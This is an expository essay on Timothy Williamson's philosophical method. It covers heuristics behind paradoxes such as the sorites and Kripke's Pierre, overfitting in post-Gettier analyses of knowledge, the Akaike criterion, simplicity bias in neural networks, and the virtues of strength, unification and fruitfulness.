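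The fake barn case alone is not enough reason to reject a theory of knowledge. Mary's case belongs to a family of cases for which the verdict has replicated much better. The replications make it unlikely that the verdict is peculiar to one culture, or that philosophers share it only because people who disagreed never became philosophers.

But agreement can't show that a verdict is true if everyone makes the same mistake. When every laboratory uses the same badly designed apparatus, repeating the experiment gives the same wrong answer. Williamson thinks this happens in philosophy, where the badly designed apparatus is part of the human mind.

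### Three heuristics and how they fail

A heuristic is a quick, mostly reliable and often unconscious way of answering a kind of question. For example, people sniff food to find out whether it has gone off, which usually works, but some food goes bad without smelling bad. Williamson thinks that many philosophical paradoxes arise in the same way as optical illusions, when a generally useful heuristic fails in a particular case. Of the four heuristics he discusses, the one for sentences with "if" matters mainly for his theory of what "if" means, but the other three show how widespread the problem is.

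He calls the most general one the persistence heuristic, and sums it up as "small changes don't matter". Suppose you read that a woman in London took a step towards a man and then slapped him. If someone asks where she was when she slapped him, you will answer "in London", although the story told you only where she was before the step. If you learned yesterday who the president of Tajikistan is, you will give the same name today without checking whether the president died overnight. We have little choice, since nobody can keep rechecking everything. We use databases in the same way, without checking every day that each address in them is still correct.

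The heuristic goes wrong when we apply it repeatedly. Ten thousand grains of sand, suitably arranged, make a heap. Taking one grain away seems too small a change to turn a heap into something else, so 9,999 grains make a heap, and so do 9,998. After 9,999 steps we conclude that a single grain makes a heap. Philosophers call this a sorites series, after the Greek word for a heap. Williamson thinks that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap stops being one, although we can't find out what it is. If he is right, the principle that removing one grain makes no difference is true at 9,998 of the 9,999 steps, so it's not surprising that we find it convincing.

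Many philosophers have thought that the principle is part of the meaning of vague words such as "heap". Williamson replies that we use the same heuristic with precise words. The answer about the woman in London comes just as naturally whether we think of London's boundary as exact or vague. An exact boundary only makes it easier to notice that we are near the edge and should stop relying on the heuristic.

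We use the disquotational heuristic to report what people say and believe. We normally report what someone said by repeating their words, changing "I" to "she" and so on. If we think they were sincere, we conclude that they believe it. If they refuse to say it when the question comes up, we conclude that they don't. Saul Kripke described a case in "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979) where this goes wrong. Pierre, who grows up in France speaking only French, hears about London and says "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and says "London is not pretty", never realising that this is the city he used to call "Londres". We conclude from his French that he believes London is pretty, and from his English that he believes it isn't. Yet he is perfectly logical, and reasoning alone would not show him his mistake. He also refuses to say "London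 is pretty", so we conclude by the same heuristic that he doesn't believe London is pretty, which contradicts our earlier conclusion that he does.

The problem doesn't depend on translation from French, since Williamson has an example entirely in English. Someone doesn't realize that Mike Brearley, who captained the England cricket team, and J.M. Brearley, who lectured in philosophy at Newcastle, are the same man. This person says, "J.M. Brearley was once a professional philosopher, but Mike Brearley never was." If Brearley overhears, he can truly report, "The speaker said that I was once a professional philosopher, and also that I never was." By the heuristic, the speaker believes both.

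Kripke seems to have thought that such cases reveal something incoherent in the concept of belief. Others have proposed that whether a report of someone's belief is true depends partly on how that person thinks of the city or the man. In his *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson says we should look to the psychology of how people read one another's minds. Everyone knows that we sometimes misjudge what other people think, and we use the same ability when we imagine Pierre's case.

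We use the weighing heuristic to combine reasons. We picture putting the reasons for doing something in one pan of a scale and the reasons against it in the other, and see which side is heavier. On this picture, two reasons in favour are always better than one. Williamson shows that this isn't true in general. In his example, someone draws a number from 1 to 12 at random, and you win $100 if you guess correctly whether it is odd or even, and lose $100 if you don't.

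- One informant, whom you rightly trust completely, tells you that the number is 2, 4, 6 or 7. Three of these four numbers are even, so this is a good reason to guess "even".
- Another equally trustworthy informant tells you that it is 7, 8, 10 or 12. Taken alone, this is an equally good reason to guess "even".
- But only 7 is on both lists, so the two reasons together prove that the number is odd.

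Defenders of the scales can say that each piece of testimony becomes a reason to guess "odd" once you have the other. But then the scales don't help you decide, since you have to use probabilities to work out what the reasons support together before you know which pan to put them in. The mistake can also matter in practice, for example when a court is deciding how much to compensate a black woman for discrimination. If it adds up what she suffered as a black person and what she suffered as a woman, it may miss what she suffered because she was both.

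None of this shows that philosophers should stop trusting their judgement altogether. Our eyesight depends on fallible heuristics too, and we still learn a great deal by looking.

### When it is fair to blame a heuristic

Heuristics could become an excuse for ignoring any counterexample. A theorist whose theory has absurd consequences could say that they only seem absurd because of some heuristic, and no case could ever count against the theory. Williamson therefore sets a demanding standard. In discussing the defence of justified true belief, he says that anyone who wants to explain away a verdict in this way must:

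1. say what the heuristic is;
2. give independent evidence that people really use it;
3. show how it produces the verdict in question;
4. explain why the word nevertheless refers to what the theory says it refers to, so that the verdict is false.

The last requirement is easy to overlook. What a word means depends largely on how people use it. If everyone applies "know" by following a certain rule, perhaps knowledge is whatever that rule picks out, in which case the verdict is true. Williamson thinks we should interpret a community's words so that, as far as possible, its members turn out to know a lot. Heuristics are part of what we interpret, so a good interpretation should make them fairly reliable. But where a heuristic leads to contradictions, no interpretation can make all its results true.

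We can apply the standard to Williamson's own treatment of heaps. He names the heuristic and shows how using it repeatedly leads to the paradox. His independent evidence is the way we answer questions about London and Tajikistan. This is persuasive, but it comes from everyday examples, and he leaves the experiments to psychologists. The hardest part is explaining why "heap" should have an exact cut-off. He can say that if 5,000 grains and 10,000 grains both make a heap, everything in between should too, because a word with gaps in the middle of its range would make the heuristic fail more often than necessary. This is a reason to expect a single cut-off, but not to expect it at any particular number. Williamson accepts that how we use a word, together with other natural constraints, may leave the exact number partly to chance.

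His critics can fairly say that linguists don't usually work like this. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* accepts that speakers make mistakes, but thinks we can often recognise these as departures from competent use. If competent speakers use a word consistently, a theory of its meaning should explain that use, not attribute it to a heuristic. This objection is good where the pattern is consistent, but weaker for sorites series and for Pierre, because there ordinary use of the words leads competent speakers to contradict themselves.

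### The test applied to Mary's Ford

A defender of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief could say that Mary does know, and that a heuristic makes us think she doesn't. Williamson says we shouldn't dismiss the idea out of hand, but he knows of no promising attempt to meet any of the four requirements.

It isn't easy to find a suitable heuristic. Nagel, in *Mindreading in Gettier Cases and Skeptical Pressure Cases*, begins with our everyday ability to tell what other people know, believe and want from superficial signs, such as which way they are facing. This ability is certainly real and certainly fallible, but it is large and varied, and the defence needs a particular rule that goes wrong in Mary's case. Williamson suggests that we may follow the rule of assuming that other people know what is true unless we notice something that stands in their way. On its own, this rule would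 lead us to say that Mary knows. To get the opposite verdict, we have to add that her reliance on Nogot's deception stands in her way. We then need to explain why it is a mistake to treat her reliance on the deception as an obstacle to knowledge, rather than something we are right to notice.

In 2003, Weatherson made the best-known attempt to explain what "know" refers to. He suggested that a word refers to whatever best combines matching people's use of it with being a natural category, not an arbitrary one. Truth, belief and justification seem to be natural categories, so perhaps "know" refers to the combination of the three, even though we don't use it that way for people like Mary. Weinberg and Stephen Crowley replied that knowledge itself may be more natural than the combination. They also doubted that anyone could tell which of two candidates is more natural, such as justified true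 belief or true belief from a reliable source.

Williamson argues that justified true belief isn't a natural combination. Mary is justified in believing, falsely, that Nogot owns a Ford. From this she can deduce that either Nogot owns a Ford or it rained in Lima on a certain day, so she is justified in believing that too. If it did rain, the "or" statement is true, and if Mary believes it, the theory implies that she knows it, although she has no idea what the weather was like in Lima. Any other truth could replace the one about rain. In a simple formal model where justification carries over in this way, the theory implies that the things a person knows are exactly those formed by joining a truth and a justified belief with "or". It would be odd if our ordinary word "know" stood for something so artificial.

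Williamson also has arguments that don't depend on our verdict about Mary. We explain what animals and small children do by saying what they know, such as where the food is, but it seems out of place to ask whether a toddler's beliefs are justified. The theory also doesn't suit philosophers who think justification depends only on what is going on in a person's mind. Two people could have exactly similar minds and true beliefs, although only one has reliable eyesight. If knowing by sight requires reliable eyesight, only that person knows, but on these philosophers' view both have justified true beliefs.

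These arguments make the case against the theory less error-fragile, because it no longer depends on a single kind of verdict. Each argument can still go wrong. One could deny that Mary has to believe the odd sentence about Lima, or say that toddlers' beliefs are justified in some undemanding sense. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if all the arguments went wrong in the same direction. Weinberg can still say that we should keep the theory under consideration, on the grounds that verdicts in general are less accurate than philosophers assumed. He doesn't have to trace this particular verdict to a faulty heuristic. But he would have to answer the arguments that don't come from Gettier cases.

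### Whether "data" are just intuitions under another name

Daniel Greco, a philosopher at Yale, describes Williamson as a "paradigmatic bullet biter", someone willing to accept the strange consequences of a good theory. In his review of *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (Greco 2025), he also questions how well the book fits with Williamson's earlier work. According to readers who discussed the review at Leiter Reports, Greco found a tension between the earlier account of evidence and the new talk of data, but no inconsistency. One of them objected more strongly that Williamson, after arguing powerfully that philosophers should stop treating facts about their own minds as their evidence, now seemed to be bringing those facts back as "data". This reader considers data a thoroughly psychological notion. Another thought that sceptics could now restate their old argument by saying that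 our data, rather than our evidence, are unreliable.

It is easy to read the book this way. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Argumenta's call for papers for a special issue on the book, the editors write that "philosophy employs intuitions as its data".

The best reply starts from Williamson's comparison with measurement. The thermometer reading "20 degrees" is about the temperature of the room, even if the thermometer is broken. Similarly, the datum that Mary doesn't know is about Mary, even though we got it by making a judgement. If it were about our judgement instead, it would be true as long as we made that judgement, whether or not Mary knows. So Williamson's worry about false data makes sense only if the data are about the subject matter, as he always said the evidence was.

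The distinction between data and evidence is useful in science, although one of the critics at Leiter Reports called it an invention with no use there. Scientists constantly talk about errors in their data. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, describe data as representations produced by a process of inquiry, and think we should judge them by how well they serve particular purposes. Since representations can be inaccurate, data can contain errors even though facts can't be false.

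The sceptic's argument is no stronger than before either. Even if some of our verdicts are false, we may still know the others, and whatever we know is evidence. We can't always tell which verdicts we know, but Williamson never claimed that we could. For example, Ann, looking at a distant tree, knows that it is at least 10 metres tall without knowing that she knows this. If evidence is knowledge, she has evidence without being in a position to know that it is evidence.

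The critics are right that the emphasis has changed. Greco's essay *Biting Bullets* describes how *The Philosophy of Philosophy* defended philosophers' judgement against people who thought it specially disreputable, whereas the newer book attacks a range of philosophical views for trying too hard to fit such judgements. To decide which judgements to give up, Williamson has to rely on facts about how people think, for example that they ignore small changes. E = K allows this, because what we know about our own minds is evidence like anything else we know. But philosophers then need more psychology than the earlier book suggested, and they can't work out from E = K alone which of two conflicting verdicts to keep.

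## Trading fit against simplicity

A philosopher who suspects that some accepted verdicts are false, but doesn't know which, shouldn't try to find a theory that agrees with all of them. Scientists call this mistake overfitting, which means complicating a theory until it fits the errors in the data as well as the truths. Williamson thinks overfitting is common in philosophy, and explains it with the problem of drawing a curve through a set of measurements.

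### Curves that fit too well

Suppose someone measures a quantity *y* at several values of another quantity *x* and wants an equation that relates them. A polynomial is an equation such as *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*², and its degree is the highest power of *x* in it, so a straight line has degree 1. Two points fix a line, and three points fix a curve of degree 2. In general, a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass through *n* points, as long as no two have the same value of *x*. We can adjust each of its *n* coefficients (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) separately. Scientists call the independently adjustable parts of a model its degrees of freedom.

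A theory that fits the data exactly can predict badly if the data contain an error. Suppose the truth is *y* = *x*, and someone measures *y* at *x* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and gets 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4. Only the middle measurement is wrong, by one unit. The polynomial of degree 4 that passes through all five points predicts that *y* will be 15 when *x* is 5, and 51 when *x* is 6. The straight line closest to the points, *y* = *x* + 0.2, predicts 5.2 and 6.2. The line also makes the error easier to notice, because it misses the wrong measurement by 0.8 and the other four by only 0.2. The polynomial fits all five exactly, so its fit doesn't reveal the error.

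When new measurements arrive, one can raise the polynomial's degree and fit everything exactly again. Williamson points out that the new curve usually has more humps and dips than the old one and will almost certainly miss the next measurements too, so the curves don't get gradually closer to the truth. Scientists therefore accept a looser fit in return for fewer degrees of freedom.

### The Akaike criterion

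In the early 1970s the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much better the fit has to be to justify an extra parameter, or adjustable number. A model nearly always looks better on the data used to fit it than on new data, and extra parameters make the difference larger. Akaike estimated how much larger, and subtracted the advantage. If the errors in the measurements follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, a model's score is

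*n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*

where *n* is the number of measurements and ln is the natural logarithm. RSS is the summed squared error: take the gap between each measurement and the curve, square it, and add up the results. The number of fitted parameters is *k*, which includes one for the typical size of the errors. The lower score wins.

Suppose we have 20 measurements and are choosing between a straight line and a curve of degree 6. The line has a slope, a starting height and an error size, so *k* = 3. The curve has seven coefficients and an error size, so *k* = 8.

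| Model | RSS | *k* | *n* ln(RSS/*n*) | 2*k* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 40 | 3 | 13.9 | 6 | 19.9 |
| Sixth-degree curve | 28 | 8 | 6.7 | 16 | 22.7 |

The curve cuts the squared error by 30 per cent, but the line still has the better score. The curve would need an RSS below about 24.3 to beat it. More data can justify a more complicated theory. With 200 measurements and ten times the RSS for each model, the curve would have the better score, 83.3 against 144.6, because random errors are very unlikely to produce so large an improvement over so many points.

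The formula is an approximation that works when there are many more measurements than parameters. It fails for a curve that goes through every point, since the RSS is then zero and the score is minus infinity. The standard correction for small samples widens the line's lead in this example, to 21.4 against 35.8. Philosophers who have a few dozen cases rather than thousands should be correspondingly slow to complicate their theories.

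Philosophers of science had long wondered why scientists should care about simplicity. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used Akaike's work to give an answer. If the data contain random errors, a simpler model will often predict new data better than a complicated one that fits the old data more closely. A straight line, for example, can predict better even when everyone knows that the true relation isn't exactly straight, so the argument doesn't show that the simpler model is more likely to be true. Sider had suggested that simplicity counts in a theory's favour only at the most fundamental level of physics and metaphysics. Williamson relies on Forster and Sober's argument and uses it against Sider, since geologists and economists have to worry about overfitting as much as particle physicists do.

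### The analyses of knowledge after Gettier

Williamson's main example of overfitting in philosophy is the search for a definition of knowledge. After Gettier's paper, philosophers tried to repair the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. They added a condition with "and" when a proposed definition included someone who seemed not to know, and an alternative with "or" when it excluded someone who did seem to know. A repair for one case often caused a failure in another, and the definitions kept getting longer.

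Harman's ban on reasoning through falsehoods was one early repair. In 1967 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed another, which requires a causal connection between the fact a person knows and their belief in it. This explains why Mary doesn't know that one of her friends owns a Ford, since Havit's Ford played no part in causing her belief. But in the fake barn case, the real barn causes the man's belief in the ordinary way, and in 1976 Goldman himself judged that the man doesn't know it is a barn.

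Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. By this condition, a man looking at a barn doesn't know it is a barn if he would have believed the same of a fake. Nozick then considered a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, her family would have told her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them. The condition therefore implies that she doesn't know he is well, although she can see him. Nozick added that we must hold fixed the method the person used to form the belief, and then he needed a further rule for people who use several methods at once.

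Kripke still found a problem with Nozick's theory. Suppose that none of the fake barns in the area is red, and the man is looking at a real red barn. If no red barn had been there, he would not have believed there was one. But if no barn had been there, he might have been looking at a fake of another colour and believed it was a barn. So the theory implies that he knows he is looking at a red barn but doesn't know he is looking at a barn.

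Williamson compares this to ancient astronomers adding another small circle to a planet's orbit whenever they found a new discrepancy. He finds it striking how little the philosophers resisted the complications, which they took to be hidden structure in an ordinary concept. But small children use the word "know" with ease, while deciding whether one of the later definitions applies to a case is more like a lawyer's work on a badly drafted statute. It is hard to believe that the children are using such a definition.

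The barn case also shows how bad data could have distorted theories. Goldman and others changed their theories because of it, but people in general may not share their verdict, and epistemologists may have spent years fitting their theories to an error.

Bad data can't be the whole explanation, because Williamson accepts most of the verdicts in question, including the one about Mary. He doubts that overfitting led anyone to throw away a correct definition of knowledge, because he thinks knowledge can't be defined in terms of belief, justification, causation and the like. If he is right, the definitions failed partly for a reason unrelated to errors in the data. Someone who fits polynomials to perfect measurements of a wave will also get bad predictions outside the range of the measurements, and will need a higher-degree polynomial each time the range grows. A series of theories may likewise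 keep failing because of the terms they use, even when the data are correct.

### Signs of overfitting

Since nobody can calculate an Akaike score for a theory of knowledge, philosophers have to look for symptoms:

- *Added clauses.* A new condition deals with the case that prompted it and explains nothing else, like Nozick's rule for people who use several methods.
- *Exceptions.* The theory says "unless" or "except when", and the only reason for the exception is that the theory would otherwise be wrong.
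- *Repeated failure on new cases.* Each version fits all the cases known when its author proposed it, and fails soon afterwards.

Statisticians often test for overfitting by fitting a model to part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. Philosophers could do something similar by stating a theory before they consult some of the cases. This would be difficult with the famous cases, because every epistemologist already knows them.

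Another symptom is a model that yields only what its maker put in by hand. In an example from Greco's *Biting Bullets*, someone rolls a die behind a screen, and a woman who can't see it gives each of the six numbers an equal chance. She then learns that the number is prime. In the standard model of belief, she now gives 2, 3 and 5 a chance of one in three each, and we can work out which bets she would accept. In this model she is a perfect logician, as Ann was in Hintikka's. To allow for someone who isn't sure whether 4 is prime, we can double the possibilities to twelve, with each number prime in one and not prime in another. But then learning that the number is prime has no automatic consequences for what she thinks the number is, and we have to stipulate them one by one. The new model can describe people's logical mistakes, but it no longer predicts anything about the woman's bets.

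Arbitrary choices can also be a sign of overfitting. Williamson imagines someone looking from a distance at a clock face with one hand and no markings, who learns roughly but not exactly where the hand is pointing. In the simplest models, as in Ann's case, the person knows some things without knowing that they know them. Philosophers who think that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it can avoid this result by dividing the clock face into sectors and saying that the person knows only which sector the hand is in. But the clock face is perfectly round, so nothing about it determines where the sector boundaries should go. Williamson has proved that this problem affects every model that preserves the principle, provided that the person learns something but not everything about the hand's position. A defender could point out that human eyesight isn't perfectly symmetrical either,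 but it would be strange if a general principle about knowledge depended on that.

### What counting parameters misses

Williamson admits that the number of parameters is only a rough measure of complexity. One reason is that several numbers can be coded as one. For example, we can combine 0.123 and 0.456 into 0.142536 by taking digits from each in turn, and then recover both from the result. Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets implies that, with some care, we can do this for any fixed number of real numbers, even if their decimals never end. A model with eight parameters therefore has an equivalent with one.

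Williamson's other example is the sine curve, a regular wave. It has three parameters, which set the height of the waves, how close together they are, and where they start. If the waves are close enough together, the curve can pass very near almost any set of points. A cubic equation has four parameters, so the sine curve is simpler if we just count parameters. But no scientist would choose the sine curve without some independent reason to expect a wave.

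The simplicity of philosophical theories is even harder to measure, because philosophers can always introduce a new word. Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher, used "warrant" for whatever turns true belief into knowledge. Knowledge is then warranted true belief, which sounds simpler than any of the definitions that followed Gettier's paper. But someone still has to say what warrant is, and Plantinga's own account of it is long.

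Parameters are easier to count in formal theories of meaning, where theorists list them explicitly. Suppose you say that rhubarb is disgusting, and Ana says that it is delicious. You seem to disagree, yet neither of you seems to be mistaken. Some theorists explain this by adding a parameter for a standard of taste, so that what you said can be true by one standard and false by another. Williamson suggests that we can manage without it. If each of you was talking only about your own taste, you were both right and didn't really disagree. If you were both talking about what people in the conversation like, you did disagree, and you were both wrong. We may think we see a disagreement in which nobody is mistaken because we confuse these two situations. He doesn't think that new parameters are always bad, and some have proved useful, but he wants theorists to count them as a disadvantage.

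Williamson offers no formula for weighing fit against simplicity, and thinks it takes experience and good judgement. Scientists often decide this way too, but Weinberg raises a worry about it in *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting*. Philosophers who compare theories for elegance may end up relying on intuitions about elegance instead of intuitions about cases, and the new intuitions may be no better. Weinberg thinks they should find out how many errors their verdicts about cases contain, since more errors favour simpler theories ("more noise means simpler curves").

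### Noise and bias

Noise consists of errors that scatter irregularly, like those of a thermometer that reads sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Weinberg finds a lot of noise in verdicts on Gettier cases. People are less convinced that someone like Mary lacks knowledge if they have just read about someone whose justified belief is false. They are also more willing to say that a person knows about a pen if someone has secretly replaced it with a nearly identical one than if the belief turns out true for some quite different reason. In one experiment, participants read that a detective "thought" a suspect was guilty, and later had to fill in the missing verb from memory. When the story resembled Gettier's, nearly half wrongly remembered reading "knew".

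These results are a reason not to fit a theory to every detail of the verdicts. But philosophers usually work with the verdict that most people share, which removes much of the noise. If that verdict is wrong, most people must be making the same mistake.

The most serious objection to Williamson's use of overfitting comes from McIntyre's *Parsimony and Overfitting* (2026), which argues that when philosophers' intuitions are unreliable, the cause is usually systematic bias, as in a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high, and not noise. McIntyre calls the preference for simple models that protects scientists against noise "non-ideal parsimony", and accepts that experience strongly supports it. Philosophers need "ideal parsimony", which doesn't depend on there being noise to guard against, and McIntyre thinks science supports this only weakly.

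Williamson makes the objection harder to answer by comparing heuristics to badly designed apparatus, which produces bias. Preferring simpler theories doesn't help if the bias affects all the data. If all five measurements in the earlier example had been one unit too high, they would have fitted the line *y* = *x* + 1 perfectly, and nobody would have suspected an error.

But simplicity can help with a bias that affects only some of the data. Suppose the measurement at *x* = 2 comes out as 3 every time because the ruler has a flaw at that point. Repeating the measurement won't reveal the error, but fitting a straight line still will, because the other four measurements are good. Since Williamson thinks heuristics are mostly reliable, he can say that we will be able to use their correct verdicts to identify the wrong ones.

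This works better for some heuristics than for others. The principle that removing one grain makes no difference to a heap is very simple, and it agrees with our verdict at every step. Only the resulting paradox shows that something is wrong. McIntyre is therefore right that the comparison with curve fitting can't by itself justify philosophers' trust in simplicity. Philosophers also need evidence about where people's judgement goes wrong, which is why Williamson wrote about heuristics and overfitting in the same book.

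Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, had already argued that scientists' reasons for valuing parsimony don't carry over to philosophy. He examined two theories that philosophers recommend because they posit fewer kinds of thing: physicalism, on which everything is physical, and nominalism, on which there are no abstract objects such as numbers. None of the four accounts of parsimony he considered supports either theory. The argument is less of a problem for Williamson, who doesn't mind positing many things if the principles are simple.

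### The neural-network challenge

Enrico Fermi liked to repeat John von Neumann's joke that with four parameters he could fit an elephant, and with five he could make it wiggle its trunk. An artificial neural network is in effect a very long formula with millions or billions of parameters, which a computer adjusts until the network's answers match a set of training examples. Many networks have far more parameters than training examples, yet they often do well on new examples, so perhaps scientists and philosophers are wrong to worry about degrees of freedom.

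On the usual view of overfitting, adding parameters to a model first lowers its error on new data, as the model captures real patterns, and then raises it, as the model starts to fit noise. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how the error may start to fall again if researchers keep adding parameters after the model fits all its training examples. Researchers call this double descent.

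Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, explains why. A model with only just enough parameters to fit the data exactly can do so in very few ways, and the result may be erratic. A model with many more parameters can fit the data exactly in countless ways. Fit can't distinguish between these solutions, but the usual training methods tend to find the simpler ones. Wilson shows that the same thing happens in plain linear models, and that researchers had described it by 1989.

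A polynomial can behave like this too. Wilson takes a polynomial of high degree and penalises large coefficients, more steeply for higher powers of *x*. The fit then uses the higher powers only when they improve it enough to outweigh the penalty. If the data lie on a line, the result is a line, although the polynomial could have fitted almost anything. Wilson compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with ordinary polynomials of degrees 2 and 15, on three problems and with different amounts of data. The penalised one did as well as the others or better every time. Wilson concludes that counting parameters is a poor way to measure complexity, and that it is better to allow complicated solutions but prefer simple ones.

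It is possible to put this preference in a formula. Let *K* be the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reproduces what the trained model does. If the model's error rate on *n* independent training examples is *E*, then with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* its error rate on new examples of the same kind is no more than

*E* + √((*K* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

With 10,000 examples and *δ* = 0.05, a model that takes 1,000 bits to describe can do at most about 19 percentage points worse on new examples than in training. For a 100-bit model, the limit is about 6 points. Like Akaike's criterion, the formula adds a penalty for complexity to a measure of fit, but it measures complexity by the length of the description. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit on it. Wilson reports that researchers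 used this approach on a network with millions of parameters that sorts small pictures into ten categories. They showed, with 95 per cent confidence, that it would misclassify at most 16.6 per cent of new pictures.

Measuring simplicity by the length of a description also deals with Williamson's awkward examples. A single number that codes eight others needs about as many digits as all eight together, so the coding doesn't shorten the description. A sine curve can pass close to many arbitrary points only if its frequency is specified to a great many decimal places. Philosophical theories remain a problem because the length of a description depends on the language, and Plantinga's definition is short only if the language already includes the term "warrant".

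*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a preference for simplicity explains the networks' success. Each problem had seven yes-or-no inputs, which can be combined in 128 ways. A network learned the right answers for 64 combinations and had to predict the other 64. There are about 18 billion billion ways to fill in the missing answers, and all of them fit the training data perfectly. A learner that picked one at random did no better than chance.

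The networks did much better when the correct rule was simple. The researchers then made the starting values of the parameters more spread out, which weakens the preference for simple rules but leaves the number of parameters the same. These networks still learned all 64 training answers, but they predicted much less well than the original networks when the rule was simple. When the rule was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. Mingard and colleagues explain that complex rules vastly outnumber simple ones, so a learner needs a very strong preference for simplicity to avoid them. Their work was published in a journal as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025).

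The experiment supports Williamson's general view but undermines the simplest way of applying it, which is to count parameters. Two models with the same number of parameters can overfit to very different degrees, depending on how strongly they are biased towards simple answers. Philosophers who keep adding clauses to a definition are like the unpenalised polynomial, because they can express anything in English and face no penalty for added complexity.

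Neural networks often fit the errors in their training data exactly and still predict well, and *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) describes the general question of when this does harm as an open problem. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues conclude in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025) that parsimony isn't a universal guide in science, and that scientists should use simple and complex models to complement each other.

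### Understanding and prediction

Williamson answers the challenge in a note to his chapter, saying that the networks learn from vast amounts of mostly accurate data and that people judge them by how well they predict. Philosophers and most scientists also want to understand. A network trained on people's verdicts about thousands of imaginary cases might learn to give human-like verdicts on new ones. But humans can already do that, and the network would not identify which human verdicts are false or give us a theory of knowledge that anyone could follow.

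The point about accurate data is weaker than it looks. Wilson describes experiments in which researchers deliberately mislabelled some training pictures. The models learned every wrong label and still did reasonably well on new pictures, though they got steadily worse as the number of wrong labels grew. But those errors were random. If someone had labelled every cat photographed at night as a dog, a network would have learned to do the same. McIntyre's distinction between noise and bias therefore also matters here, and this time it helps Williamson, because the errors he worries about are bias.

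Williamson's appeal to understanding fits awkwardly with the rest of his argument. Forster and Sober defend simplicity because it leads to better predictions, and Williamson complains that the definitions of knowledge kept failing on new cases. If prediction matters so little in philosophy, it is hard to see why these points should matter so much. He can reply that a theory of knowledge has to be right about new cases to be true, but that being right about them isn't enough for understanding. Someone can predict an eclipse from an old table of dates without knowing why eclipses happen. This reply is fair, but it means that the argument from prediction supports simplicity only as a guide to getting new cases right. Philosophers need some other reason to think that a simple theory explains more.

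A theory that people can understand also has a practical advantage, because they can find its mistakes. Suppose we train a network on people's verdicts about heaps. It will learn that taking away one grain makes no difference and that a single grain is not a heap, because people say both. It can match both verdicts without giving any sign that they conflict. A philosopher who writes down the principle that one grain never makes a difference has made the same mistake, but anyone who reads the principle can work out that it implies that a single grain is a heap.

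## Comparing strength, unification and fruitfulness

A theory can be simple and fit the evidence but be almost completely uninformative. For example, "Some people know some things" is simple and true, but too weak to count as a theory of knowledge. Philosophers therefore also compare theories by how informative they are (strength), how well they connect different facts (unification), and what people can do with them later (fruitfulness).

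### Strength

Theory A is stronger than theory B if A entails B but B doesn't entail A. For example, "all metals expand when heated" is stronger than "all precious metals expand when heated", because the first claim entails the second, but the second leaves open whether other metals expand.

Often neither theory entails the other, as with "all metals expand when heated" and "all precious metals and all gases expand when heated". To compare their strength, we can list the questions they are supposed to answer and see which theory answers more of them, or answers them more precisely. Counting consequences doesn't help, because every theory has infinitely many. For someone who wants to know about solids, the theory about metals is stronger. If neither theory does better on the questions that matter, strength gives no reason to choose between them.

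A stronger theory is also riskier. If theory A entails theory B, then A can't be more probable than B, since B is true whenever A is. Adding an unrelated claim, such as one about the price of tea, can also make a theory stronger.

### Unification

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim gave a well-known example of this trick in 1948. If we join Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Boyle's law about gases with "and", the result entails both without explaining either. We derive Kepler's laws only from the half that already states them, and evidence about planets still gives us no information about gases. In Newton's theory, by contrast, the same laws of motion and gravity yield, to a good approximation, both Kepler's laws and Galileo's law of falling bodies. We can't derive either without the law of gravity.

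One way to test whether a theory unifies facts is to divide it into the smallest possible assumptions and note which of them are needed to derive each fact. The theory unifies the facts if many different ones depend on the same few assumptions, but it is only a list if each group of facts depends on its own separate assumptions.

### Fruitfulness

We have to wait to judge a theory's fruitfulness, because we look for results that nobody had when the theory first appeared and for uses in fields it wasn't designed for. Such successes are impressive because the theory's author could not have adjusted the theory to fit them.

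In a 1977 essay, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five standard criteria for choosing theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He called a theory fruitful if it reveals new phenomena or unnoticed connections between known ones. He thought fruitfulness mattered especially to working scientists, who know that their choice of theory will affect what they can achieve in their careers. This gives them a good reason to work on a fruitful theory, but not obviously a reason to believe it.

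Nolan (1999), in *Is Fertility Virtuous in Its Own Right?*, argues that every kind of fruitfulness is desirable because of other, more fundamental virtues. If a theory's new predictions turn out to be true, it fits more of the evidence. If its principles also explain facts in another field, it unifies more. If Nolan is right, giving a theory credit for its new applications and then more credit for being fruitful would count the same merit twice. A record of applications is still a useful sign of the other virtues, though it also depends on how many people have tried to apply the theory.

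### What possible worlds added

We can compare theories on all three virtues by looking at the recent history of semantics, the study of meaning. In the simplest theory, a sentence affects the truth of longer sentences containing it only by being true or false. This works for "and", "or" and "not", but not for "necessarily". "Two plus two is four" and "Paris is the capital of France" are both true, but only the first stays true if we put "necessarily" in front of it.

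Possible-worlds semantics adds a parameter for worlds, so a sentence is true or false at a world. "Necessarily P" is true at a world if P is true at every world that is possible from there. Philosophers call the set of worlds at which a sentence is true its intension, so they call the theory intensional. On this theory, two sentences express the same proposition if they are true at exactly the same worlds.

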